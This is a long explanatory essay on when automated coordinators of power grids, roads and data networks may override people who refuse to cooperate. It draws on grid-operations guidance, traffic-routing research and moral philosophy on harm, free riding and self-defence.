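# When an AI that coordinates shared infrastructure may override people who refuse to cooperate

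## What AI coordinates on grids, roads and networks

Electricity grids, road systems and data networks are shared infrastructure, so what one user takes affects what remains for everyone else. Engineers long ago automated the routine part of dividing up capacity when there is too little for everyone. Controllers change traffic lights, relays disconnect failing circuits, and routers drop data when a link is full. More recently, utilities have extended this control to thermostats and car chargers in private homes, and grid operators have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast grid conditions and help their staff respond.

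Most people go along with these systems, often without noticing them, but some refuse, which raises the question of when the system may constrain them anyway. The *coordinator* is the automated system that allocates the use of a shared grid, road system or data network, together with the body that runs it. The definition includes that body, such as a utility, road authority or internet provider, because a program cannot answer to a court. A *holdout* is a person or organisation that uses or affects the shared system and refuses what the coordinator asks. An *override* is an action by the coordinator that takes effect against a holdout's present refusal. A present refusal counts even if the holdout agreed earlier, as when someone signs up in spring and objects in August. One such case is a Colorado customer whom a voluntary utility programme stopped from cooling her home below 79°F, according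 to KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026).

### The control loop

Very different kinds of coordinators run the same cycle. They measure the state of the system, forecast where it is heading, allocate what is available, send commands and check the response. That check is also the first measurement of the next cycle.

On the grid, the cycle increasingly reaches individual appliances through demand response, which means cutting or shifting electricity use on request or by remote control when supply is short. Suppose a utility forecasts a shortfall of 50 megawatts (MW) between five and seven in the evening, and a home saves one kilowatt on average when its thermostat is raised a few degrees. The utility sends the new setting to 50,000 homes, checks the load, and finds that one household in five has turned the thermostat back down. It would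 have needed to call 62,500 homes to save the full 50 MW. The coordinator detects refusal as a gap between the savings it expected and the savings it got, and it can close that gap by asking more households or by pressing harder on the ones that refused.

Utilities mostly pay for this cooperation. They offer discounts to customers who give up some control of their air conditioning at peak hours, as Roepel reported in *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat* (2026). Car chargers can wait until after midnight, and home batteries can feed power back to the grid. The industry calls thousands of such devices run together by one company a virtual power plant. *Smart Thermostats Will Soon Come to the Rescue During Heatwaves* (Gearino, 2026) describes one in Illinois, which draws on networks of home appliances, as a way to relieve the grid. The state's regulators have also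 approved a programme by the utility ComEd that will discharge small batteries during events like the heatwave of early July 2026, according to *Illinois regulators approve ComEd VPP under new clean energy law* (Martucci, 2026).

On roads, the most familiar commands come from traffic signals. Older signals follow fixed plans for each time of day, while newer ones count vehicles with sensors and give more green time to the longer queue. Assigning routes is more ambitious, because the fastest road for one driver may be the road that most needs to stay clear for the system as a whole. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assign routes and respond to deviations when drivers are free to refuse. Each driver puts tokens into a digital wallet at the start. A central planner assigns a route that takes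 account of the effect on the whole network, and checks at every junction whether the car took the assigned road. Drivers who comply get their tokens back, while those who deviate lose some and get a new route from their current position.

The model makes the chance of compliance depend on a cost difference *D*: the cost of the assigned route minus the cost of the driver's own preferred route, with any lost tokens added to the latter. The probability of compliance is then

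1 / (1 + e^*D*).

If the detour costs a driver 12 units and the preferred road 10, *D* is 2 and the driver complies about 12% of the time. A toll that the driver feels as 4 units lowers *D* to −2 and raises compliance to about 88%. In Li and colleagues' model, the felt toll is the actual toll multiplied by a sensitivity that differs from driver to driver. A stubborn driver's sensitivity is close to zero, so no affordable toll changes the result. For people who keep deviating until their wallets are empty, Li and colleagues suggest charging real money, removing them from the scheme or restricting their access to highways. Unlike a toll, a highway restriction does not let a driver pay and carry on. This is a theoretical design, not a deployed system, but it shows that a coordinator built entirely on incentives can still face the question of whether to use force.

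On the internet, the sending computers do most of the congestion control, and no central office allocates capacity. In the classic form, each sender gradually speeds up until packets of data go missing, which suggests that a link is full, and then cuts its rate sharply. This depends on most senders following the rule, because software that ignores it can take capacity from those that comply. Internet providers can act more directly against faulty or infected devices. A provider that detects attack traffic from a customer's connection can warn the customer, and it can also isolate the device from the rest of the network.

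### Why a grid must balance from second to second

Cars and data packets can wait in queues when too many arrive at once, but the wires of a power grid store almost nothing, so generators have to produce at each moment what customers are drawing. Frequency measures that balance. It is the speed at which the generators on a connected grid turn together, normally 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares the grid to a water system in which pumps fill a tank and customers drain it. The water level stands for frequency. If customers take more than the pumps deliver, the level drops, and it can drop only slightly before problems start.

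Several controls act in turn. The spinning mass of the generators slows the fall at once, and automatic governors on most generating units then add power within seconds. Over the following minutes the regional control centre, which NERC calls a balancing authority, restores the balance. It works from a single number, the area control error (ACE). Leaving aside small corrections, the calculation is:

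ACE = (actual outflow − scheduled outflow) + *K* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Outflow is the net power leaving for neighbouring areas, in megawatts. *K* is the power an area must contribute for each hertz of frequency error, and it depends on the area's size. If an area with a *K* of 1,000 MW per hertz exports exactly what it scheduled but frequency has fallen from 60 to 59.95 hertz, its ACE is 1,000 × (−0.05), or −50 MW. It must then make up 50 MW by generating more, buying from neighbours or getting its customers to use less.

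If a power shortage isn't covered and grid frequency falls too far, generating equipment disconnects to avoid damage. Each plant that disconnects leaves a larger shortage for the rest, and NERC (2019) warned that these disconnections can lead to widespread blackouts.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal was caused by excessive voltage rather than a shortage of power, but it showed that a cascade can spread too fast for anyone to ask customers for anything. Within twenty seconds, Spain lost 355 MW of generation in Granada (12:32:57), 727 MW in Badajoz (12:33:16), and 928 MW across five provinces (12:33:17). Both countries' mainland systems went down before 12:34. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructs this sequence and ranks the blackout as Europe's most severe in more than twenty years.

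### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

Grid operators therefore prepare to disconnect customers without asking. The fastest method is automatic load shedding. Relays on selected circuits measure the frequency, and when it falls to a preset value, they disconnect the circuit and everyone on it loses power. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2014) gives the purpose as stopping the decline, helping frequency recover and providing a last resort for preserving the system. People decide well beforehand which circuits to disconnect and at what frequencies. In a later version of the standard, NERC requires planners to test the design by simulation at least once every five years.

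A rolling blackout is slower, and a person orders it. When operators see reserves running out, they instruct local utilities to cut power to one area after another to keep the whole grid from going down. California's cuts of August 2020 lasted between 8 and 150 minutes per customer, according to ECOnews' *What is a rolling blackout?* (2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, has ordered controlled outages four times, and in February 2021 they reached 20,000 MW.

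Neither measure is normally an override by the definition above, since nobody on the circuit has refused anything. A household that accepted every request can still lose power to its refrigerator, lights and any medical equipment, as well as its air conditioning, because of the circuit it is on. Anyone who objects to overriding a few people therefore has to consider that the alternative may be cutting off many. A US emergency order of October 2026 allows a middle course. It authorises a power distributor to direct large customers to use their own back-up supplies if needed, which could affect data centres (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026).

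The comparison can also mislead, because an emergency alert may not lead to a blackout, and disconnecting people may fail to prevent one. On 20 July 2026, several power plants failed unexpectedly in a heatwave, and the Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid in 14 central US states, issued its level three alert for its western territory at about six in the evening, Eastern time. By then it had used some or all of its operating reserves. It lowered the alert a couple of hours later without having cut anyone off, McLaughlin reported in *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts* (2026). If utilities had locked unwilling customers' thermostats at six, they would have been trying to prevent a blackout that did not happen, though they could not have known that at the time. In the Iberian case, automatic load shedding did operate in Spain and Portugal, but ENTSO-E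 found that it could not stop the collapse because the fault was overvoltage.

### How much AI decides today

Little of what has been described so far requires AI. A relay compares a measurement with a fixed number, the ACE calculation is arithmetic, and classic congestion control is a short rule that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, by contrast, a program derives its behaviour from data. Large language models are machine-learning systems that produce text in response to a request, and AI agents are programs that use such models to act on their own.

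*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* describes where AI is used in operational technology, the equipment and software that controls physical processes such as a dam's gates or a city's traffic flow. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the document, the AI used closest to the machinery consists mostly of small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or alert an operator to a failing part. Language models are typically used in business offices, on data that staff have exported from the control network.

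They advise keeping it roughly that way. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may be too slow for the strict timing of some controls. Where a model changes control settings directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices, so they recommend thresholds at which a person must step in and a fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation. Language models, they write, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. This is guidance on good practice, and an operator could depart from it, but grid operators' own reports fit it fairly well.

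ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was using machine learning for forecasting and market monitoring by August 2025. Its models predict how much energy the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible users will draw, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and in hourly steps for up to a week. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) mentions a language model that would recommend load shedding or demand response in an emergency, but only as a potential use. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done, as well as to scattered data and a shortage of trained staff.

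More than a year later, PJM, another large US grid operator, took a similar position. It already uses an AI tool called HyperQ to review applications from new power plants, and its strategy chief sees room for AI in forecasting, outage planning and operator training. But Khan (2026) wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", and added that the operator's discretion mattered more than ever. The US Department of Energy is funding closer involvement, through AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

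When a grid coordinator acts against somebody's wishes today, a fixed rule or a human operator usually makes the immediate decision. AI can still strongly influence that decision because it supplies the forecast that the rule or operator acts on. A model that overestimates the evening peak can cause an override that no AI ordered. An operator with two minutes to decide may also struggle to question an AI's recommendation, and CISA and its partners warn that relying on AI can erode the skills needed to do so.

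### Three people who refuse

The following cases are hypothetical, and each leaves open whether a fixed rule, a human operator or an AI makes the final decision.

In a heatwave, a utility asks a household to accept a higher thermostat setting until the evening peak has passed. The household refuses and keeps its home as cool as before.

A traffic system assigns a driver a detour that will lengthen the trip but keep a crowded main road moving. The driver refuses and stays on the main road.

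Malicious software has infected a home router and is using it to attack other people's machines, but the owner's connection seems to work normally. The internet provider sends several warnings, which the owner ignores.

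## Who counts as a holdout, and when refusing is harming

When a household ignores a request to use less power, the utility sees a shortfall of about a kilowatt. It can't tell from that number whether the people inside are selfish, principled, ill or bargaining for money, and a thermostat that has stopped responding may belong to someone who left the grid last year. Some of these people have a much better claim to be left alone than others, and some have not refused anything.

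### Five people behind the same refusal

A *free rider* takes a benefit that other people's efforts produce without contributing to it. Cullity (2025) explains the free rider's reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem*. If enough others contribute, I get the benefit anyway, and if they don't, my contribution won't produce it, so either way I do better by not contributing. Contributing can mean using less, as when a household turns up its thermostat. Free riding requires that others are actually contributing. If nobody in the city turns up the thermostat, nobody is free riding, though everyone may lose power. When one more person can enjoy the benefit without reducing anyone else's, Cullity argues that free riding is wrong because it is unfair, not because it is harmful, since free riders claim a privilege that they rely on others not taking. Whether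 that unfairness could justify force is a separate question from whether free riding harms anyone.

In property law and economics, a holdout is usually *an owner who refuses in order to be paid more*. *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995) gives the example of a stadium site with several owners, each of whom may hold out for an outsized share of the gains. The last owner to sell can ask for the most, and Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, show why with a simple model. A developer needs two plots, buys them one after the other and cannot cancel a purchase. Each plot is worth *R* to its owner and *v* to the developer on its own, while the two together are worth *V*. If each bargain splits the gain evenly, the second owner's price is

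(*V* + *R* − *v*) / 2.

Suppose two owners each value their plot at 100, and a developer values the pair at 280 but has no use for a single plot. Once the developer has bought the first plot, the second owner can get 190. That leaves 90 for the first owner, who won't sell for less than 100, so the developer never starts, even though the project would have created 80 in value. If the developer can cancel the first purchase, or buys options on both plots beforehand, the owners get about 127 each and the project goes ahead. Owners who ask only what their property is really worth to them can also block a project. Miceli and Segerson mention these owners, whom the economist Steven Shavell calls "honest" holdouts.

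*An objector on principle* refuses for a reason that payment would not change, such as not wanting a company to control devices in the home or to record when the family is out. The law sometimes exempts such people. Wilkinson (2007), in *Contagious Disease and Self-Defence*, notes that 48 US states then allowed religious exemptions from vaccination and a few allowed philosophical ones. An objector can look exactly like a free rider, but it helps to ask whether the person would accept the result if everyone refused. An objector can consistently accept a blackout that includes their own home, while a free rider's plan works only if other people comply.

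*A person who cannot comply* may want to help. For example, a tenant's badly insulated flat may become unbearable soon after the air conditioning slows down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* describes a similar problem in health policy. Unhealthy behaviour is often more common among disadvantaged people, for reasons they did not create, so charging them for it can add a penalty to an injustice. A coordinator that fines every household that keeps its cooling on would probably be unfair to such tenants in the same way.

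*A person who has left the system* makes their own power and takes none from the grid. Cullity asks whether some self-reliant backwoodsmen in Idaho might be better off with no government services and no taxes, since belonging takes away some of their independence. Anyone who neither uses nor affects the shared system is not a holdout. But a house that runs on its own solar panels for most of the year and draws from the grid in heatwaves has not left, because it uses the grid when capacity is scarcest.

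### Testing the division

A family with an infant may keep their home cool because they fear the baby will overheat. They belong with the people who cannot comply, or at least cannot without a sacrifice that no one could reasonably ask of them. That can change within an evening if the utility lends them a battery that can keep one room cool. If they still refuse, it is for some other reason.

A data centre bargaining for payment resembles the owner of the last plot. Suppose a utility is 50 MW short, has found 40 MW among households, and can get the last 10 MW only if the data centre starts its own generators. The data centre can then ask for far more than the fuel costs. Its position is weaker than the landowner's because 40 MW of savings already spares many homes an outage, whereas half a stadium site is useless. In the model, a higher *v* lowers the last seller's price. The utility can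 weaken the data centre's position further by buying an option at a fixed price before the summer, which makes an override unnecessary. If interrupted computing really does cost the data centre what it asks, the data centre is an honest holdout and the utility is simply facing a high price.

The off-grid household is not a holdout. If the coordinator's records show a silent thermostat at that address, the records need correcting.

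The router owner fits none of the five types well. The owner isn't bargaining, has no stated principle, could probably fix the router and is still connected. The owner may have thought the warnings were a scam. The five types sort people by why they refuse, but the provider is concerned with what the router is doing to other people's machines. So the reason for refusing matters, but so does whether the refusal does harm.

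### The argument from quarantine

Quarantine is an obvious precedent, because it constrains people who may have done nothing wrong for the sake of others they might infect. Applied to shared infrastructure, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is permissible to compel people in order to prevent serious harm to others.
2. A holdout causes serious harm to others.
3. So it is permissible to compel a holdout.

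The first premise is the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which allows society to use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not enough, so a utility could not justify locking a thermostat just because it would save the household money. Mill also accepted that even when someone harms others, compulsion can be wrong if the person would act better left alone, or if control would cause greater evils than it prevents.

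Mill thought that people can harm others by inaction as well as by action, though cases of inaction require "a much more cautious exercise of compulsion". He also thought that a society may require the people it protects to do a fair share of the joint work it needs. His principle can therefore apply to a household that merely fails to help, but the case for compelling it must be clearer and more serious than for one that actively does damage.

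The argument also depends on the word "serious." The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that once harm means more than bodily injury, it is hard to find a non-arbitrary place to stop. A blackout that shuts down someone's breathing equipment clearly counts. If adding a few seconds to other people's journeys also counts, almost everyone who drives at rush hour is harming someone, and the principle no longer protects much liberty.

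Wilkinson also finds "preventing harm" ambiguous. Officials might quarantine a healthy man to draw an infected relative out of hiding, or to show everyone else that they are serious. That could prevent infections, but the man himself threatens nobody. Wilkinson calls him an innocent bystander and bases compulsion on self-defence rather than harm prevention, with the state defending the people an infected person endangers.

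Compelling a holdout takes more justification if they are a bystander than if they are a threat. Nearly everyone agrees that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. Overriding a bystander's rights is justified only if the good greatly outweighs the harm. Defence against a threat doesn't have to meet that standard, and a defender may even do more harm to an attacker than the attacker would have done. A coordinator can therefore justify compulsion much more easily if it can describe holdouts as threats, which is a good reason to check whether the description is accurate.

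People with an infectious disease are often not to blame for it, and philosophers disagree about self-defence against someone who is not responsible for being a threat. In Robert Nozick's example, someone throws a man down a well, and the man will crush you at the bottom unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought you may fire, while Jeff McMahan thinks the falling man is relevantly like a bystander. Wilkinson mostly avoids this dispute, because no matter how people caught a disease, they become responsible for endangering others once someone has credibly told them that they are a threat and how to stop being one.

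The router owner fits this account well if the warnings meet the same standard. An email from an unfamiliar address with a link to click is not very credible, and an infection notice without removal instructions gives the owner no way to stop being a threat.

Wilkinson's self-defence argument does not justify confining people who are not infected. Quarantining a whole apartment block will probably confine some of them, and they are not threats even if each resident was very likely to be infected. He compares it to convicting all 100 members of a crowd when 99 took part in killing a policeman and one tried to save him. By the same reasoning, self-defence would not allow an internet provider to disconnect every customer on a street because most of their routers were infected. Wilkinson leaves open that such measures might be justified on other grounds.

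### Threatening people and failing to help them

An infected person can give others a disease they would not otherwise have caught. A household that keeps its air conditioning on after several power plants fail did not cause the failures, and the utility is asking it to help make up for them. That difference puts the second premise in doubt.

According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025), the philosopher Philippa Foot held that people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going that would otherwise have stopped. In her view, they merely allow harm when they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to step in. She thought doing harm is usually harder to justify, because the right not to suffer interference is generally stronger than the right to receive help.

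By this test, the household in the heatwave, the family with the infant and a data centre that declines to start its generators all allow harm. A data centre that begins a large computing job after the emergency alert goes further and adds to the shortage. The off-grid household neither allows harm nor adds to the shortage.

The router owner is harder to place, since the attack starts from the owner's equipment while the owner does nothing. Foot accepted that people can do harm by inaction, as when an actor spoils a performance by not turning up. The owner probably fares better on Warren Quinn's account. Quinn thought that someone who lets a train run over a person in order to reach a destination has killed that person, because the train is serving the passenger's purpose, whereas the attack serves no purpose of the owner's. Wilkinson's self-defence account does not depend on whether the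 owner is doing harm, because the danger comes from the router, disconnecting it stops the danger there, and the owner has had a chance to act.

Withdrawing help raises a similar problem. Suppose the owner of a home battery switches it off while it is feeding the grid during an emergency. McMahan argues that people who withdraw their own help merely allow harm if the help was not yet working or needed more from them to keep working. On this view the owner merely allows harm, because the grid needed more of the owner's stored energy. A stranger who switched off the same battery would be doing harm.

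Some philosophers deny that the distinction matters in itself. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to do so but finds the boy already drowning and watches. The second man seems just as bad. If Rachels is right, the router differs from the thermostat mainly in how much harm it does and how likely that harm is. Critics reply that the distinction can matter in most cases even if it doesn't matter in this one.

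### How the baseline changes the answer

Whether a refusal makes things worse depends on what we compare it with. The table compares three possible baselines for a household that uses 3 kW when the coordinator wants it to use 2 kW, and for a driver who stays on a crowded main road.

| Baseline | Household | Driver | Refusing counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is absent | Adds 3 kW of demand | Adds a car | Harming |
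| The person does what they normally do | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Failing to help |
| The person does what the coordinator asks | Takes an extra 1 kW | Takes an extra space on the road | Harming |

Comparing what people do with what would have happened in their absence counts too many of them as threats. A household that complied and now uses 2 kW still adds to demand, so by this baseline anyone using electricity to cook dinner is a threat. The comparison can also excuse people who do harm. Woollard and colleagues describe a Gestapo officer who tortures a man to death when a colleague would have done the same in his absence. The man would have died anyway, but the officer clearly killed him. Likewise, a driver who blocks an ambulance is not excused by the fact that another car would have taken the same space.

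Normal use as a baseline is closer to how most people think about their own electricity, but it favours whoever already uses the most. By that baseline, a mansion that normally draws 15 kW adds nothing by continuing to draw 15 kW. The coordinator's request is also a poor baseline because it makes every refusal count as harmful. It assumes that the coordinator was entitled to set the share, which is part of what the holdout disputes.

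Default settings can also affect whether a refusal looks like harming. If the utility only sends a request, a household can refuse by doing nothing. If the utility raises the thermostat remotely, the household has to turn it back down, which looks more like an act, though the household uses the same amount of electricity either way. Frances Kamm suggests that the right baseline is usually what would happen if the person did not intervene, but on that view a utility could turn a failure to help into a harm by changing a default.

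Wording can have a similar effect. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When one plan was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when the same plan was described as one in which 400 would die. A coordinator that announces "each refusal takes power from your neighbours" has chosen cooperation as the baseline for its customers.

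This problem mostly doesn't arise with quarantine, because the people at risk start out healthy, which gives an obvious baseline for judging harm. Grid capacity has no such baseline, since people build it and then have to decide how to divide it.

### Can one household make a difference?

Even if refusing to save power can be harmful, a household may object that its own kilowatt makes no difference. Saving one kilowatt won't make up a 50 MW shortfall, and using one won't cause a blackout when there is enough power. Every household can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, there may be a blackout.

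Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) replies with a thought experiment in which a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can notice the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that acts can be wrong because of their imperceptible effects. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), which draws heavily on Parfit, describes thousands of factories that each spread their pollution so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any of them, yet people still fall ill from the total.

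One kilowatt changes a grid's frequency by a millionth of a hertz in an area with a *K* of 1,000 MW per hertz. A change that small harms nobody by itself. People are harmed when the total crosses a threshold and a relay or an operator cuts them off, so it is more useful to ask how likely one household is to push the total over that threshold.

Kagan answers this kind of question with expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of *T*, each purchase has roughly a 1 in *T* chance of triggering an order for *T* more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. Now suppose that a household's refusal has a 1 in 100,000 chance of tipping a grid into a blackout that would cut off 200,000 homes:

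1/100,000 × 200,000 = 2 homes

The refusal will almost certainly change nothing, but on average it blacks out two homes, which is a large harm compared with the benefit of a few hours of extra cooling.

The result depends on the probability, and *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) shows why we cannot simply assume it. Budolfson imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print more next month only if he sells over 18,000. Buying one shirt has almost no chance of pushing sales past 18,000. We can infer little about the expected effect of one more purchase from the average effect of all purchases, because the spare shirts absorb the extra demand.

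Power reserves work like the spare shirts. On a mild evening with plenty in reserve, the chance that one household causes a blackout might be 1 in 100 million, for an expected harm of 0.002 homes losing power. Once the reserves are gone, Kagan's reasoning fits much better. Suppose operators are already cutting off blocks of 1,000 homes, and each block frees 2,000 kW. An extra kilowatt then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of forcing them to cut another block, so on average it cuts power to half a home. Budolfson quotes Allan Gibbard making a similar point about "gas cheats". If a gas system is likely to be under strain even when everyone cooperates, Gibbard argues, it makes sense to estimate the harm of one cheat by dividing the harm of many cheats by their number.

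On most evenings, a household can therefore reasonably say that its refusal makes no difference, but in an emergency it cannot. A grid operator measures its reserves, so it can often tell whether there is an emergency, while the household usually has to take the operator's word. But expected harm does not distinguish holdouts from everyone else, because a kilowatt of demand carries the same risk whether it comes from a household that refused or from one that complied and then started the tumble dryer. To say that only the first household is doing harm, the coordinator still has to defend a baseline.

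## How much refusal a shared system can absorb

Before overriding anyone, a coordinator should determine how much refusal its system can absorb, because refusal that is harmless on a mild evening can cause harm in an emergency. *Tolerance* is the share of users who can refuse before the shared system loses a stated amount of performance or fails. If a fifth of households can refuse without causing an outage and only a tenth do, locking the thermostats of those who refuse doesn't help prevent one. As more people refuse, performance declines gradually in some systems, while in others it barely changes until refusal passes a certain point and then drops sharply.

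### Two roads

The standard example of gradual decline goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road is shorter but gets congested, so it takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it.

Drivers who think only of themselves take the narrow road, since it never takes more than an hour and usually takes less. But if everyone does this, it takes exactly an hour, and nobody gains from having the shorter road. The average travel time when a share *x* takes the narrow road is

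*x*² + (1 − *x*),

which is lowest when half the drivers use each road. The average is then 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes. This is the system optimum, the allocation with the lowest total cost to all users.

Now suppose a coordinator can get a share *a* of the drivers, up to one half, to take the wide road. Everyone else takes the narrow road, which now needs only 1 − *a* hours, so the average is

*a* + (1 − *a*)².

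| Drivers sent to the wide road | Their trip | Holdouts' trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 min | 60 min |
| 10% | 60 min | 54 min | 54.6 min |
| 25% | 60 min | 45 min | 48.75 min |
| 50% | 60 min | 30 min | 45 min |

Half the drivers can refuse without increasing total travel time. If only a quarter comply, the average trip takes 0.8125 hours, and the city still gets three quarters of the possible time saving. The delay caused by one more refusal depends heavily on how many drivers have already refused. When compliance falls from 50% to 49%, the average trip gets longer by less than half a second, but losing the last 1% of compliant drivers adds about 36 seconds.

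However, the drivers who comply spend an hour on the road while the holdouts spend half an hour, which encourages more drivers to refuse. The temptation is also strongest when the scheme works best, because a driver who defects saves about six minutes if a tenth of drivers are complying and about thirty if half are. Without a toll or some other sanction, drivers could keep defecting until everyone is back on the narrow road.

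This gives the coordinator a reason to override even a driver whose refusal harms nobody, because others may copy it. Wilkinson's self-defence argument would not justify this, since the driver threatens no one. The coordinator could instead ask each driver to take the wide road on alternate days. Everyone would then average the same 45 minutes, which is fair and 15 minutes less than if all drivers chose for themselves. However, each driver could still save half an hour by cheating on a wide-road day.

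### What a coordinator can guarantee with partial control

Researchers call this problem *Stackelberg routing*. A coordinator assigns routes to the drivers it controls, and the other drivers then pick whichever route is fastest for them. The usual measure is the total travel time divided by the lowest possible total. In Pigou's example, that ratio is 4/3 with no coordination and 1 when the coordinator controls half the drivers.

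The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden proved limits on how far total travel time can exceed the optimum when parallel roads join the same two places and a coordinator controls only some of the drivers. The coordinator works out the optimal traffic on each road, then uses its drivers to fill the roads that would be slowest, since selfish drivers avoid those. If it controls a share *a* of the drivers, total travel time is at most 1/*a* times the optimum, however delay grows with traffic. If delay grows linearly, the limit is 4/(3 + *a*) times the optimum. With half the drivers under control, these limits are 2 and about 1.14. They are worst cases, and a particular network may do much better, as Pigou's does.

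Road networks are rarely just parallel roads. Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, study networks of any shape with linear delays. Their coordinator copies the optimum at a smaller scale, so that if it controls a fifth of the drivers, it puts a fifth of the optimal traffic on every road. For ordinary cars, earlier work had shown that this keeps the ratio below

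(1 + √(1 − *a*))² / (2(1 + √(1 − *a*)) − 1),

or about 1.21 with half the drivers under control. Kolarich and Mehr extend the method to roads where automated cars take up less space because they can follow each other closely.

Scaling down the optimum is simple but can waste cooperation. On Pigou's roads, a coordinator directing half the drivers would send half of them down the narrow road, where they would have gone anyway. The average trip would take 48.75 minutes, compared with 45 if the coordinator sent all its drivers down the other road. How much refusal a system can absorb therefore depends partly on how well the coordinator uses the people who comply.

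More efficient cars don't remove the need for coordination either. Kolarich and Mehr cite a limit on how inefficient traffic can become when all cars, automated or not, choose their routes selfishly. Total delay is at most 4*μ*/(4*μ* − 1) times the lowest possible, where *μ* is the ratio of the delay an automated car adds to the delay a human-driven car adds, on the road where that ratio is lowest. The formula applies when *μ* is above 1/4. The limit is 4/3 if both kinds of car add the same delay, and 2 if automated cars add half as much. So although each automated car causes less congestion, selfish routing can leave the network further from its optimum.

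### When more compliance changes nothing

In some networks, travel times improve only if the system controls a minimum share of drivers. Suppose the wide road also gets congested, and takes half an hour plus *y* hours when a share *y* of drivers use it. If drivers choose for themselves, three quarters take the narrow road and one quarter the wide road, and both trips last 45 minutes. The average trip is shortest, at about 43 minutes, when 37.5% of drivers take the wide road.

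If the coordinator sends 20% of the drivers to the wide road, traffic doesn't improve, because some of the drivers who would have chosen that road take the narrow one instead, and the wide road still carries a quarter of all drivers. Traffic improves only once the coordinator controls more than 25% of drivers, because then no selfish drivers are left on the wide road to move away, and it reaches the optimum when the coordinator controls 37.5%.

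The system can absorb refusal by 62.5% of drivers with no loss, but at 75% the whole benefit is gone. Raising compliance from 10% to 20% by force would take away the holdouts' choice of road without getting anyone to work sooner. A coordinator would have to know whether compliance was above or below the threshold before it could claim that an override helped.

### Advice that allows for refusal

A coordinator may also be able to predict who will refuse and plan around them. Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, tested this in a simulated city with a four-by-four grid of junctions. Cars travel between four of the junctions in every combination, with 1,200 an hour on each of the 12 trips, on top of other traffic. The travel time on each road is

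free-flow time × (1 + 0.15 × (traffic / capacity)⁴).

A trip on a road filled to capacity takes 15% longer than on the same road when empty, and at twice its capacity the trip takes 3.4 times as long as when empty. Diverting a few cars from an overloaded road can therefore save far more time than diverting them from a quiet one.

The simulated drivers weigh each route's risk, time and tolls, plus a personal penalty for ignoring the recommendation. The lower a route's total, the more likely they are to choose it. The coordinator does not know these preferences, so it trains a machine-learning model on 200 days of past recommendations and choices. The model predicts with about 86% accuracy whether a driver will comply. The coordinator then recommends one route to each driver, allowing for the refusals it expects, to bring the number of cars on each road as close as possible to the optimum.

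Bang and colleagues report that total travel time came within about 2% of its level under perfect compliance, though the difference is 2.5% based on the figures in their results table. When all drivers chose selfishly, total travel time was 77% higher than under perfect compliance.

Predicting refusal accounted for very little of that improvement. Advice that wrongly assumed everyone would comply performed within 2.7% of advice that predicted refusal, so the simulated network could absorb refusals almost as well without prediction. Bang and colleagues expect prediction to matter more in complex networks with more varied drivers.

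The model also assumes that drivers who reject a recommendation spread evenly over the other routes, whereas on Pigou's roads they all take the same shortcut. Real drivers who reject a detour often have a particular faster road in mind, so their refusal could do more damage than the model predicts. The simulation compared ways of giving advice and did not gradually raise the share of drivers who refuse, so it doesn't show how large a share the network can absorb.

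### A few controlled cars

Motorway traffic sometimes stops for no visible reason. One driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of stopping and starting moves backwards through the traffic. A single car can weaken such a wave by driving at a steady speed and leaving a gap in front to absorb the braking.

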